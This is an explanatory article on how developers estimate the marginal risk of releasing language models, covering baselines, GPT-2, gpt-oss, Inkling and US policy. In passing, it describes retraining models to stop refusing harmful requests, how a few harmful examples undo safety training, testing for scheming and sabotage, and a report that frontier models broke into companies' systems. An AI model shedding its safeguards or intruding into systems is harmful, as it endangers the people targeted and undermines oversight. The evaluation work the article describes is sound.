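# Marginal risk in decisions to release language models

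## What marginal risk means and what it is measured against

The marginal risk of releasing an AI model is the expected harm if the developer releases it minus the expected harm if the developer does not. Most of the discussion concerns large language models, whose knowledge is useful to a chemist or a network engineer but could also help somebody make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Marginal risk includes only the danger a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and earlier models, not all the danger it poses. The estimate therefore depends on what the developer counts as already available.

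The set of things already there is the baseline. With B for the baseline, m for the new model and R for expected harm:

marginal risk of m = R(B with m) − R(B)

R(B) is the expected harm when people have only the tools and models in the baseline, and R(B with m) is the expected harm when they also have the new model m. Marginal risk is the second minus the first. Absolute risk is the expected harm from a model, with no baseline subtracted. Total risk is the expected harm from all available models together. A model can have high absolute risk but almost no marginal risk if the people who would misuse it already have something that works as well.

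Usage varies, but *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, uses "absolute risk" for the total amount of risk. It also explains that working with differences in risk is more practical because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has the data to estimate the total reliably. A simple model shows how comparison helps. Suppose N people a year attempt some attack, each succeeds with probability p, and each success does damage D. The risk is then R = N × p × D. N and D are mostly guesswork, but if a release changes neither, the ratio of the new risk to the old depends only on p, which experiments can at least approximate. If the release also leads more people to try, N rises too, and comparing success rates understates the harm.

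The result can also come out negative. Defenders use models as well as attackers, and a release that helps them more lowers R.

### Release, safeguards and thresholds

How a developer releases a model affects both sides of the subtraction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advice from over 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access. The levels differ mainly in who holds the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights, and outsiders reach the model through an app or a programming interface, as with OpenAI's GPT-5. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, and the developer cannot recall it. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which deters casual users but does not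 stop people who have already downloaded the model.

Safeguards are measures that limit the misuse or theft of a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, screening inputs and outputs with classifiers, banning accounts, and securing the weights. The developer of a closed model can use all of these and tighten them later, but few still work once other people run a model on their own computers. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. They conclude that evaluators should judge a closed model as its provider runs it, and an open-weight model by the worst that a well-resourced group could get out of it through further training. In the formula, m therefore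 stands for the product itself if the model is closed, and for the most dangerous version that could be made from it if the weights are open. Because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, it is also part of every later B, at least if B includes current models.

Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve such frameworks. Nine of them contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree or similar background to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s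 RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the early version of its framework to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026.

Thresholds of this kind usually refer to uplift, the improvement a model gives a person at a harmful task compared with a stated baseline. An uplift trial measures this by giving some participants the model and others only the baseline tools. Uplift is a change in p, or in a proxy for p such as the score on a laboratory exercise. Calculating marginal risk also requires N and D.

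### The baselines in use

The simplest baseline is what a person can find without AI, from web search, textbooks and published papers. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, as METR quotes it, sets a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats at the point where a model adds expected harm at severe scale over a "baseline without generative AI". Amazon's looser wording refers to material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues point out that "existing tools" might include other companies' models, and the policy doesn't make clear whether it does.

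A developer can also fix the baseline at a past year. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI set its "High" threshold for biological and chemical threats by how much a model helps novices who already have unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, before it took safeguards into account, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members then included OpenAI and Anthropic. The difference matters because ChatGPT came out in late 2022. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), a workshop paper, nonetheless classifies 2023-level technology as "pre-AI". "Fixed baseline" is a safer name, since neither the 2021 nor the 2023 baseline changes over time.

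A third possible baseline is the developer's own previous model. It is the most convenient one, because the developer can run the same tests on both models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety-testing document released with that model, names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main model for comparison. This kind of comparison measures the change from one model to the next but omits the change accumulated over earlier releases, and the baseline changes with every release.

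The remaining baseline is other developers' current models. A developer may compare its model with a competitor's, which may be closed and have its own safeguards, or with the best open-weight model, which anyone can get with the safeguards removed. Microsoft's 2025 framework makes the second comparison when it considers the uplift a model gives beyond currently available tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". Tse and colleagues compare open-weight releases with existing tools and with proprietary models. They ask for the heaviest scrutiny, including outside audits, when an open-weight model exceeds the closed frontier, and for much lighter measures when it falls well below. Either way, the baseline rises whenever someone releases a better model.

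Standard definitions don't settle which baseline to use. Williams and colleagues define marginal risk as a difference from some baseline and leave the baseline open. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines it as the increase beyond the risk "already posed by existing models or other technologies", so the baseline includes existing models. But the glossary's example of a baseline for an uplift study is internet access without AI. Someone who reports an uplift figure from such a study as marginal risk has changed baselines, possibly without noticing. The workshop paper on pre-AI and post-AI baselines found that developers don't consistently state which one they use, and Tse and colleagues add that most current evaluations make no systematic comparison with a baseline.

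### A worked example

In an invented example, an attacker succeeds 2% of the time with web search, 3% with models from 2023, 8% with today's best open-weight model, and 9% with the model a developer is considering releasing.

| Baseline | Success with the baseline alone | Success with the candidate as well | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2% | 9% | 7 points |
| Models of 2023 | 3% | 9% | 6 points |
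| Best open-weight model today | 8% | 9% | 1 point |

If 100 people a year make the attempt, nine succeed on average after the release, whichever baseline the developer subtracts. The three comparisons differ even more as ratios. The attacker's chances are 4.5 times as high as with web search, three times as high as in 2023, and about an eighth higher than with the open-weight model. All three comparisons are arithmetically correct, but they measure different changes. Seven percentage points is the change since attackers had only a search engine, and one point is the change from this developer's decision today. Five of the six points between these figures come from models already released after 2023.

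The baseline also determines how much a safeguard appears to be worth. Suppose the developer keeps the candidate closed, behind safeguards that hold anyone who attacks with it to 4%. Measured from web search, the model now adds 2 points instead of 7, so the safeguards are worth 5 points. Measured from the open-weight model it adds nothing, because the attacker does better elsewhere, and the same safeguards are worth a single point. If they are expensive, or annoy honest customers, the second calculation makes them hard to justify. (It assumes that the attacker knows about the open-weight model and can switch to it without trouble.)

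A single framework can use both calculations. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes thresholds for noticing a dangerous capability from thresholds for deciding whether the model is acceptable to deploy with its safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each measured capability against a fixed baseline, but each also had a competitor clause, under which other developers' models could affect the safeguards required. The candidate in the example could therefore count as dangerous because it adds 6 or 7 points over the fixed baseline, and still qualify for weaker safeguards because it adds only 1 over other developers' models.

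### The staged release of GPT-2

The question arose before the term "marginal risk" did. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It initially withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the model in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

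In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the report that accompanied the largest version of GPT-2, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) discussed how to compare different models' potential for misuse. They wrote that a key consideration was the time and expertise needed to produce text of a certain quality "with the aid of a model versus without it". This comparison also measures the difference a model makes, but in effort rather than harm.

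Releasing in stages also gave OpenAI something like a previous-model baseline. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a *New York Times* article from its opening paragraphs and asked readers whether the results were credible. Readers found hand-picked samples from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. Samples from the two larger versions reached around 75%, statistically similar to real articles. In a follow-up where a script screened the outputs instead of a person, the two largest versions differed less than the 355-million and 774-million ones did, so by that measure the last release added less than the one before it. A disinformation campaign needs more than text that survey readers find credible, though, and OpenAI also relied on its monitoring of online forums, where it found talk of misuse but little sign that anyone was acting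 on it.

OpenAI also considered other groups' models in its decision about releasing GPT-2. A group at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated actors could reproduce the results even if OpenAI withheld the weights, and observed that the effect of one publication decision often depends on the decisions of others. Before the announcement, OpenAI had been unsure whether, and how quickly, other laboratories would publish similar systems, so it was in effect guessing at the baseline, B. GPT-2 has since become part of the baseline for later releases, including the set of 2021 tools that OpenAI's own framework uses as its baseline.

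### Four views

Later writers have drawn different rules from this comparison. Some argue that a developer or regulator should judge a release by the harm it adds, and that a finding that a model is dangerous means little until someone has checked what people could do without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this view into a framework for open models in 2024.

A broader baseline includes every released model. The argument for it is that an open-weight model cannot be recalled and that withholding an equivalent model protects nobody. On this view, the decision in the example should be based on the 1-point figure.

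Opponents of that step want to hold the baseline fixed or limit total risk, because increases that look acceptable one at a time can add up. They would act on the 6 or 7 points, or ask whether nine successes a year is tolerable at all.

The remaining view allows comparison with other developers' models only under conditions, such as proof that the other model is as capable and public notice that the developer has lowered its safeguards. Several companies have written such rules, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

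## The case for judging a model by the harm it adds

Withholding a model prevents only the harm that depends on its release. In the worked example, nine attackers in a hundred succeed if the model is released, but two of them would succeed with web search alone, so withholding it prevents only seven successful attacks. Absolute risk includes all nine and so overstates what withholding the model would achieve. This holds for every baseline, though the number to subtract differs.

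Other measures can reduce the harm that a release decision does not affect. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, recommends aiming some interventions at choke points downstream of the model. An email filter can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it, and controls on laboratory supplies hinder anyone who tries to make a pathogen.

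Withholding a model also means losing the benefits of releasing it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) list what people can do with open weights. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to an outside company. Scientists can repeat an experiment years later, whereas closed developers regularly retire models that research depended on. A small firm can adapt an existing model instead of paying to train one, which for Meta's Llama 2 series cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. Kapoor and colleagues also concede that the economic benefits are largely undocumented.

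A developer who judges a model by the harm it adds has to judge its benefits the same way. If a model duplicates what anyone can already download, it adds little danger, but it also adds little benefit for a hospital that uses it. Counting only the added harm but all of the benefits biases the comparison towards release.

Differences are also easier to estimate than total risk, as Williams and colleagues argued, but a developer still has to guess the number of attempts, N, and the damage, D. It needs both to weigh the harm against the benefits, because the difference in expected harm in the worked example is N × D × (0.09 − 0.02). If there could be anywhere from one to 100 attempts in a century, the release adds between 0.07 and 7 successful attacks. Comparison is most useful when p barely changes, because then the added harm is close to zero whatever N and D are, as long as the release doesn't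 bring in new attackers.

### The six steps, applied to two kinds of misuse

Kapoor and colleagues wrote their framework for open-weight models, including image generators. It compares the risk from these models with the risk from closed models or existing technology. They adapted its six steps from threat modelling in computer security and applied them to the automated search for software vulnerabilities and to sexual images of real people made or altered without their consent.

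The analyst first identifies the threat by specifying the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and what resources they have. For example, those who search for vulnerabilities range from lone hackers to states. The makers of intimate images are typically individuals or online groups who target public figures or people they know.

The second step is to assess the risk that exists without open-weight models. Cyberattacks and fake sexualised images both predate these models. Attackers have long used fuzzing tools, which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing defences. Abusers used Photoshop and later face-swapping software, and by 2020 a single Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.

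The third consideration is existing defences. Companies layer their security so that one flaw does not expose everything, and they pay outsiders to report bugs. The defences against intimate images were weaker. Platforms can take images down, and a non-profit coordinates removals across platforms, but the software runs on ordinary devices and had already spread widely.

The analyst looks for evidence of added risk only at the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated vulnerability detection with an open-weight model. When they gave a piece of flawed code to ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open one, both found the flaw. The closed model's provider would also struggle to recognise misuse, since defenders ask for the same help finding flaws in their own code. There was plenty of evidence of added risk for intimate images. Users had fine-tuned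 open image generators to depict particular people and shared the results with non-experts, and several documented incidents had harmed real people.

The fifth step is to assess how easily society could defend against the new risk. In cybersecurity, defenders can add language models to their own fuzzing tools, and they have better access than attackers do to the systems they protect. Image generators run on a phone or laptop, so it was too late to limit their availability. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more feasible to crack down on models tuned specifically for abuse and on the abusive images.

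Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. The cybersecurity analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models won't dramatically shift the balance towards attackers. The image analysis assumes that people will keep misusing models already released, even if later ones have robust safeguards.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for vulnerability detection and considerable for intimate images. Neither finding is enough to decide whether to release a model. They acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit, leaves out the downsides of not releasing, and covers only risks that people have already identified.

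### What earlier studies had skipped

Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, by how fully each covered the six steps.

| Misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Evidence of added risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing | full | partial | none | none | partial | none |
| Cyberattack | partial | none | partial | none | partial | none |
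| Disinformation | full | partial | none | none | partial | full |
| Biological weapons | full | none | partial | none | none | none |
| Voice-cloning scams | full | partial | partial | partial | partial | full |
| Intimate images | full | partial | none | partial | partial | none |
| Child sexual abuse material | full | full | full | full | full | full |

Nearly all the studies described the threat well, but most didn't compare the risk with and without the model. The biological study considered how untrained people might obtain and make a pandemic pathogen, but didn't check what the same people could learn from the internet. The disinformation study gave evidence that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of running fake accounts and evading moderation, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably larger. Only the study of child sexual abuse material completed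 all six steps. As a baseline, it found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of such material on the forums it examined, and it traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, an open image generator.

Seven studies is a small sample. Kapoor and colleagues chose the studies themselves and did not require that a study set out to make a comparison. Some of the researchers worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. Kapoor and colleagues caution that a study they scored as incomplete may still be sound, but it can't show on its own that open models have increased the risk.

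These findings concern models from 2023 and early 2024, and the conclusion about cybersecurity is the most outdated. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that their models had broken into other companies' systems, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber capabilities. Llama 2's success in spotting a flaw in a short piece of code is weak evidence of what models like these can do. The assumption that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence now needs its own evidence.

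In biology, two early trials cited by Kapoor and colleagues found that language models gave no significant advantage over internet access. Researchers have since run trials with newer models, and test scores have risen sharply. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's August 2025 tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, Chinese open-weight models did about as well, and the top scores were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These results are consistent with a small marginal risk over rival models and a high absolute risk, but they don't measure how much a person gains compared with having no model.

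A comparison made on release day can also go out of date even if nothing new is released. Tse and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1 as an example. Its stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get past its refusals, and later fine-tuning can weaken its protections further.

### Marginal risk in US policy

The US government adopted the idea in July 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI had asked the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments, and its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), defines marginal risks and benefits as those that open weights add compared with closed models or other technologies.

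NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. It had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from search engines, other non-AI technology or smaller models, and greater than the risk from open weights already in circulation. The last condition matters most for policies that restrict weights, because they can do little about copies people already have. A danger that a closed model poses just as much as an open one fails the first condition, however serious it is, because NTIA wanted to know what openness adds. A developer deciding whether to release a model in any form would instead compare the risk if it is released with the risk if it is not.

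NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It judged that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information on the internet did, and that the marginal cyber risk was unclear. It therefore supported developers' freedom to publish weights for the time being, and advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it, and be ready to act. It also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

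In January 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) went further than the previous document when it published a second draft of its voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Their stated scope is "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". Under the guidelines, developers should assess each threat relative to the tools attackers already have, "such as existing models or other digital tools". Days after the draft came out, President Trump revoked the executive order behind both documents.

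It is hard to say whether current policy judges models by the harm they add. In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a framework for voluntary government testing before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it would exempt open models. Xinhua adds that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, and that open-weight models might face review later if they made a breakthrough. Such a rule resembles a marginal-risk rule because it ignores models behind the frontier, but it depends on capability and doesn't estimate added harm. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not check its wording.

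Some of the monitoring NTIA wanted is happening. NIST lists 2026 evaluations by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

### A precedent from the railways

Rail engineers have long used a comparative safety rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe as existing comparable ones. French law uses the near-synonym GAME, with *équivalent* in place of *aussi bon*. A 2003 decree made the rule binding on new urban guided transport, such as metros and trams. The rule is now in a 2017 decree, and STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the state's technical service for guided transport, explains how to demonstrate compliance. Because the rule applies to the system overall, a designer can accept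 more risk in one part if another part makes up for it.

The appeal for AI is obvious. Engineers don't have to settle how many deaths a metro may cause, because the safety record of existing lines gives them a standard. (Aviation regulators do set a limit on the probability of catastrophic failure.)

However, a newly released model adds to the models already available, whereas a replacement train takes an old one out of service. Suppose the old trains on a line cause two serious accidents a decade. If their replacements cause no more than two, the total cannot rise. If the operator instead keeps the old trains and adds an equal number of new ones that cause up to two more, the total can reach four. Railways also expand, and the European standard *EN 50126-2* (2017) covers new systems integrated into existing ones, but an added line at least carries more passengers as well as causing more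 accidents.

A second model as dangerous as the first doesn't necessarily double the harm, since the same attackers may simply choose between them. But it can still add harm if it is cheaper, reaches people who couldn't use the first, or succeeds where the first fails. A model could therefore pass GAMAB because it is no worse than one already available, yet still have positive marginal risk. NTIA's warning about equally unsafe systems rules out using the comparison this way.

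The analogy is also weak because existing trains have an accident record, while existing models have very little comparable record for catastrophic misuse. But GAMAB is stricter than much of the debate about AI in one respect, because the applicant has to demonstrate that the new system is safe enough. In some cases, an earlier STRMTG guide also requires an outside assessor to evaluate the method of demonstration and state inspectors to formally approve it.

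### Who should bear the burden of proof

In AI policy, people have often used marginal risk to put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. GitHub, which hosts open-source software, wrote that the evidence of marginal risk from open release "does not substantiate government restrictions", as quoted in the notes to NTIA's *Background* chapter. Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla also asked NTIA to focus on marginal risk. Support went beyond companies with an interest in open models, and included the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works to prevent epidemics.

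The objection is that insufficient evidence of marginal risk is not evidence of low risk. How much a null result should reassure anyone depends on how likely the study was to find the risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model adds serious risk. If a study would detect that risk nine times out of ten and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If it would detect the risk only one time in ten, the chance falls to about 18%. Kapoor and colleagues themselves scored four of the seven earlier studies as offering no evidence at the comparison step, so the lack of findings on marginal risk in those four should reassure us no more than a null result from the weaker study would.

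The acceptable amount of doubt depends on the stakes. Let b be the benefit of a release, h the harm if the model does add serious risk, and p the probability that it does. Releasing is worthwhile when b is greater than p × h, which is the same as p being less than b/h. If the possible harm is twice the benefit, as it might be for a tool that writes somewhat better phishing emails, a developer can tolerate any p below 50%, and even the weak study is enough to justify release. If the harm is a hundred times the benefit, p must be below 1%, and neither study is enough to justify release.

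NTIA expected that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arise only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous capability. That delay may be tolerable for a closed model, but not for one with published weights, because nobody can recall them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) therefore puts the burden on the developer, who should first offer restricted access, wait long enough for problems to appear, and publish the weights only after establishing sufficient confidence in its risk management.

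Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never help an attacker, and a regulator who demanded such proof would stop almost every open release. The Stanford brief warns that licensing and liability would burden open developers most, because they cannot control what others do with their models. It adds that licences for models trained with very large amounts of computing would not cover the image generators behind the best-documented harms, which take far less computing to train.

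Requiring evidence from the developer, but not certainty, can meet both concerns. The developer has the model first and can test it most easily, and the standard of proof can rise with the severity of the harm and the difficulty of reversing the release. A developer should wait to release open weights that exceed anything already available in a field like biology if it has no comparison to show. If a regulator wants to block a modest writing assistant, the regulator should have to explain why. The method of comparison doesn't assign the burden to the regulator, and the NIST draft already calls for developers to assess marginal risk before they build a model and to account for areas of uncertainty.

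## The case for counting released models in the baseline

A release decision affects only what happens afterwards. Models that people have already downloaded will stay on their computers whatever the developer decides, and someone who can't get help from one model can turn to another. People who favour a moving baseline therefore want R(B) to describe the world on the day of the decision, including every downloadable model. On this baseline, withholding the candidate in the worked example prevents one successful attack in a hundred rather than seven. The argument applies better to open-weight models that attackers can find and use than to closed ones, because a closed model's provider can later ban an attacker or withdraw the model.

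A developer that exercises restraint loses money and customers, even if it prevents few attacks. Williams and colleagues criticise comparisons with competitors, but they grant that a company might reasonably ask why it should pay for safeguards that don't make the world appreciably safer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have put versions of this reasoning into competitor clauses. The reasoning also applies to theft, since guarding a model's weights achieves little if the thief can download an equally capable model. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let developers compare their models with open ones when deciding how well to secure their own weights, but it is less clear whether the code allows the same comparison for safeguards against misuse.

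Biosecurity researchers occasionally reason similarly. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds relatively little risk, whereas work on a new pathogen introduces a new risk. But those laboratories operate under strict regulation, as Williams and colleagues point out, and AI developers do not.

A duplicate of an available model adds little benefit as well as little danger, but supporters can reply that much of a model's value doesn't depend on its peak capability. It may be cheaper to run or easier to adapt, and people may want to inspect how a particular company trained it. Such a model could help honest users a great deal without letting anyone do something more dangerous than before. However, attackers also like models that are cheap to run and easy to adapt, so a developer who counts these features as benefits should also count them as possible sources of harm.

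### OpenAI's gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded that attackers could not train the larger model further to reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also concluded that releasing the model would not significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Only the second conclusion uses released models as the baseline, because OpenAI defines High in biology by comparison with the tools of 2021.

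OpenAI tested this by acting as the attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests and then to perform as well as possible in each field. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. They also gave more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases to the difference from existing technology, because the company could do little once the weights were public.

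They compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3, a leading closed model, and with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking).

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss-120b against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 1 point higher | about level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
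| Long questions about biological threats | lower | within noise of all three |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | lower | significantly higher than all three |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | about equal on average | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | 3 points lower | no comparison |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | both 0% | no comparison |

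The biology results are from a near-final version of the model. In the model card, which used the release version, o3 also leads on hands-on knowledge. On both protocol tests, every model scored below the human expert scores OpenAI used for comparison, which were 54% for the published protocols and 36.4% for the unpublished ones.

In the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public could not get, as an upper estimate of what someone might extract from the ordinary version. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and gpt-oss mostly scored lower, so it was probably below High as well. Attackers could already download the Chinese models but not o3, so only the comparison with the Chinese models shows what the release would add, and OpenAI made that comparison only in biology. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological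 capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. They write that the results contributed to the decision to release.

How reassuring the o3 comparison is depends on where the High threshold lies, which outsiders could not check. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations, so the fourth, on published protocols, seemed especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them.

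METR's review was narrow by design. OpenAI invited only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and it adopted nine of the 17 that METR made. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider anyone with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model for legitimate purposes and then publishes the result.

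The baseline also moved while OpenAI was testing. At first DeepSeek R1-0528 was the main comparison, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. After Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art. If OpenAI had decided before those releases, the same model would have looked like a larger step. Supporters of a moving baseline would accept this, because a release changes less once similar models are available.

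Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk alongside that comparison, because a series of open-weight releases could gradually bring the frontier to high or critical levels without any one of them being a clear jump. Both approaches led to the same conclusion for gpt-oss. The decision would have been harder if the model had been above the High threshold and equally dangerous models had already been available for download.

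### Thinking Machines' Inkling

The comparison with released models mattered more to the decision on Inkling. Thinking Machines published the model's weights on July 15, 2026, and released a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on July 30. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company was focusing on customisation rather than trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. In the final phase of training, the company used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, so earlier releases helped to produce Inkling as well as forming its baseline.

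In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines explained that because neither model was among the most capable, it mainly asked whether releasing them would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed.

It ran three sets of internal tests. The first covered offensive cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and examined whether the models could apply relevant knowledge in realistic settings. The second used direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which a model uses software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. In all three sets, both models performed similarly to other open-weight models.

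Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might escape human control, such as sabotage, scheming or awareness of being tested.

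Thinking Machines also fine-tuned the models to estimate how dangerous someone could make them, and it credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of test. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

The company called a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient" to justify release. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, its customisability or its accessibility could make harmful capabilities meaningfully easier to use.

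Published scores support the claim that Inkling was behind the frontier. In Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the open-weight model GLM 5.2 scores 82.7% on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, against Inkling's 63.8%. On the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, GLM 5.2 leads by 40.1% to 29.7%. But these tests measure general abilities. The card doesn't give scores for weapons or hacking tests, or name the rival models behind the finding about them, so outsiders have less to check than they do in OpenAI's documents. The card does name rivals in its table of safety scores, but those scores measure how models respond to harmful requests, which matters less when anyone can retrain a model to comply.

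Thinking Machines describes its approach as a high-level framework, not a complete standard for releases. It hasn't settled what evidence should justify wider access, or how uncertainty should affect the decision. It says that a model held back today may become safe enough to release later, as conditions change. The baseline includes defences as well as models, so R(B with m) can fall if defenders have had time to patch their systems, even though m hasn't changed.

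### How Meta, Microsoft and Amazon worded it

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each included a comparison in their safety frameworks in February 2025. Meta's was by far the most demanding. Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe, and promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. Under the definition that Williams and colleagues quote, a model reached this threshold if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

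The earlier worked example shows how much the wording matters. Attackers succeed 2% of the time with web search and 8% of the time with the best open-weight model. The table applies each test to the candidate model, which raises the success rate to 9%, and to a hypothetical model that raises it to 50%.

| Wording in 2025 | Candidate at 9% | Candidate at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: the scenario would not occur without this model | not met | not met |
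| Microsoft: uplift beyond available tools, including open-weight models | 1 point | 42 points |
| Amazon: uplift beyond public research and existing tools, if "tools" excludes other models | 7 points | 48 points |
| Amazon: the same, if "tools" includes other models | 1 point | 42 points |

Microsoft and Amazon ask how much a model helps. Read literally, Meta's test was whether the attack needs this particular model, which it doesn't if anyone can succeed without it. Meta could have avoided this result by defining a scenario narrowly enough, for instance by scale or cost, that the 8% no longer counted. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied the test in practice.

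Suppose two equally capable models could each enable an attack that nothing else can. If both are available, neither uniquely enables the attack, because an attacker could use the other, yet the attack would be impossible if neither had been released. The test can identify the risk from whichever model is released first, because no equivalent is available yet. But if each developer expects the other to release, each can argue that its own model makes no difference.

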